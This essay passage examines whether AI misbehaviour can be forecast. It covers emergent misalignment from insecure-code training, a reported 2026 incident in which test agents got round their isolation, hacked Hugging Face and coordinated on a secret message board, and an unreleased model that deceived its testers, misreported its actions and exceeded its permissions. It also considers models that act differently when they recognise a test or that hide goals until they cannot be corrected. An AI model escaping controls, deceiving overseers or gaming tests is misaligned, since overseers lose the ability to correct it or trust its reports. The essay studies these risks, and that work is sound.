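Training can change a model in ways nobody intended. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a research nonprofit, gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes, without telling it that the code was insecure. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also said that AIs should enslave humans and suggested poisoning a husband whose wife was tired of him. It gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on a selected group of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger group, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley called the discovery "a totally accidental finding", and the team named the effect emergent misalignment.

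Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, told 80,000 Hours that the researchers ran a small survey asking people to predict the result without revealing it, and that people did not expect it. He also knew of no earlier theory that predicted it. Testing a smaller model would not have helped much. Quanta Magazine reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect less often, and that GPT-4o mini didn't show it at all unless specifically asked for code. A cautious developer who tried the training on GPT-4o mini first could easily have concluded that the training was safe.

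More recent work makes the result look less mysterious. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close each of 822 test questions was to the harmful training examples in the model's activations before any harmful training. The closer the question, the worse the trained model's answers tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance ranked the questions perfectly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations before the training could predict behaviour after it.

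A developer could use such measurements to decide which questions to check first. The measurements would have been less help to the people in Evans's survey, who needed to foresee that training on insecure code could cause misalignment at all. Li and colleagues already knew that their kinds of training data could do so, and they reported the correlation from the best-performing layer of each network, which probably inflates the figure. A harder test would be to publish a forecast for a new kind of training data before training a model on it.

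The effect also varies in ways that make forecasting difficult. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the misalignment rate fell by about half on average. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt to reproduce the finding in 12 open models that succeeded consistently in only two. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the apparent cure depended largely on the length of the answers. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that the measured rate depends on the judge, the threshold for calling an answer misaligned and the questions asked.

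### How well people have forecast

People can also forecast AI without fitting curves, by asking experts in the subject or people who are good at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for a tournament about long-term risks, including AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups did about equally well overall.

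Subject experts did not clearly outperform skilled forecasters, so the record gives no strong reason to prefer either group's view of the longer term. The record also covers only about three years. Someone who is good at predicting the next three years may be bad at predicting what follows a superintelligence, and nobody can score forecasts about that yet.

AI may soon make better forecasts than either group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems' results on its test are now statistically hard to tell from those of superforecasters, though it warns that this may change as more questions resolve. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares new AI systems with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. Good Judgment works with superforecasters and has an interest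 in the matter, but the objection is fair, and the institute plans a new round with human forecasters. If AI does forecast this well, people could ask it about the next AI, but they might have trouble checking its forecast.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that more than 1,000 AI agents were involved.

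OpenAI had foreseen the general danger, since it tried to isolate the models, and it also had more specific warnings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the break-in first appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

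The models' earlier behaviour did point to what they did in July, which supports the case for extrapolation, even though people failed to predict it. The July behaviour would have been hard to predict from a scaling law, because the model mainly responsible was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecaster who looked only at size would have had no particular reason to worry about it.

The harm happened during testing, before the company had released that model to the public, so the usual advice to test before release didn't prevent it. OpenAI made its first statement on 21 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it disclosed on 5 August that the agents had coordinated on a secret message board, and published a full report on 26 August. OpenAI had asked two research groups, METR and Redwood, for an independent analysis,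 but only of events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the weeks in which the warning signs appeared.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

Testing worked better two months later. In late September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, didn't always report accurately what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do (Apexa Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

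Tests on earlier systems supported opposite forecasts for GPT-6.1. GPT-6 Astra had behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, and anyone who extended that trend would have expected GPT-6.1 to behave better still. But Eastern Eye reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra carried out an unauthorised cyberattack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on a smaller set. Extending that trend would have led to a forecast of worse behaviour. The second forecast would have been closer to the truth, but a forecaster had to know beforehand which measure to trust.

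OpenAI was trying to fix a different fault, a tendency to stop before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the new model improved in this respect and that OpenAI still has to find out why the model's conduct got worse. The two changes may well be connected, though that is easy to say with hindsight. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle may also keep going when it lacks permission.

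What the tests missed is still unknown. If OpenAI had released the model, users might have found further faults or might have found none.

### The first system that people can't correct

All of this evidence comes from systems that people could still stop. A later system may be impossible to stop, because it can copy itself out of people's reach or defeat anyone who tries. Yudkowsky and others argue that people have to get that system right at the first attempt, because they won't be able to repair it afterwards. No earlier test will have put a system in quite the same position. Similarly, ten years of balanced tills show that a cashier is honest when the manager counts the money, but they are weaker evidence of what she would do on a night when she could take everything and never be found.

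Testers could pretend to give a model that opportunity, but a capable model might recognise the pretence. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.5 per cent of them. If its successor recognises 99 per cent, the rate in tests will fall to 0.05 per cent. The developers will see a tenfold improvement, even though both models misbehave equally often in real use.

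Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The AI Security Institute noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes justified an attack by reasoning that it was harmless. A model might attack more readily when it has identified its targets as simulated. The institute pointed out that the model had still failed to follow its instructions, but the rate of such attacks in real use remains uncertain. So when models can recognise tests, a developer can't simply add a safety margin to the results, because they could overstate or understate the danger.

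Gradualists, who expect a long series of intermediate systems, answer that escaping correction is a matter of degree. The agents that reached Hugging Face escaped from a test and did damage outside it, but were then brought back under control. Gradualists say that before any system can escape permanently, weaker ones will try and fail, or escape for only an hour or a day, and people will learn from each attempt. Developers can also watch models in real use, which doesn't have to be simulated. In September, during the training of another OpenAI model, an agent got past the restrictions on its internet access. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

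This is a good answer to the claim that earlier systems can teach us nothing about the critical one, but it is weaker against the possibility MIRI raised, that a model behaves well until it is strong. Failed escapes by clumsy models that try too early will reveal little about a model that waits until it can succeed. The reply also depends on each model being only a small step beyond the last. Two and a half hours was soon enough in September, but it might not be if Vinge is right about speed, or if AI does so much of the research that the steps become much larger.

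### What each side should expect to see

If the gradualists are right, published forecasts of behaviour should start coming true. Before training its next model, a company could state how often it expects the model to exceed its permissions, both in tests and in real use, and let outsiders compare the figures with the results. If such forecasts held up for several generations of models, including one trained by a new method, people would have much better reason to trust the next forecast. The gradualists' case would also be stronger if every serious fault found after release had already appeared in a milder form in an earlier model, as the faults behind the July break-in had appeared in May.

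Those who doubt that tests on earlier systems predict the next one should expect more cases like GPT-4o mini, in which a small model's behaviour doesn't show what the same training does to a larger one. They should also expect a widening gap between how models behave in tests and how they behave in use. Developers could look for this gap by replaying real tasks as tests and checking whether the model behaves differently, or by using interpretability to suppress whatever the model uses to recognise a test. If suppressing it made misbehaviour rise sharply, and the rise were larger in each new model, good test results would become weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

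A model that waits to act on hidden goals until people can no longer correct it would produce almost none of this evidence. Until then, its developers' forecasts would come true, its faults would be mild and familiar, and it would behave as well in real use as in tests. Developers could distinguish it from a safe model only with evidence about its goals, and searches for hidden goals still miss many of the ones that researchers have planted.
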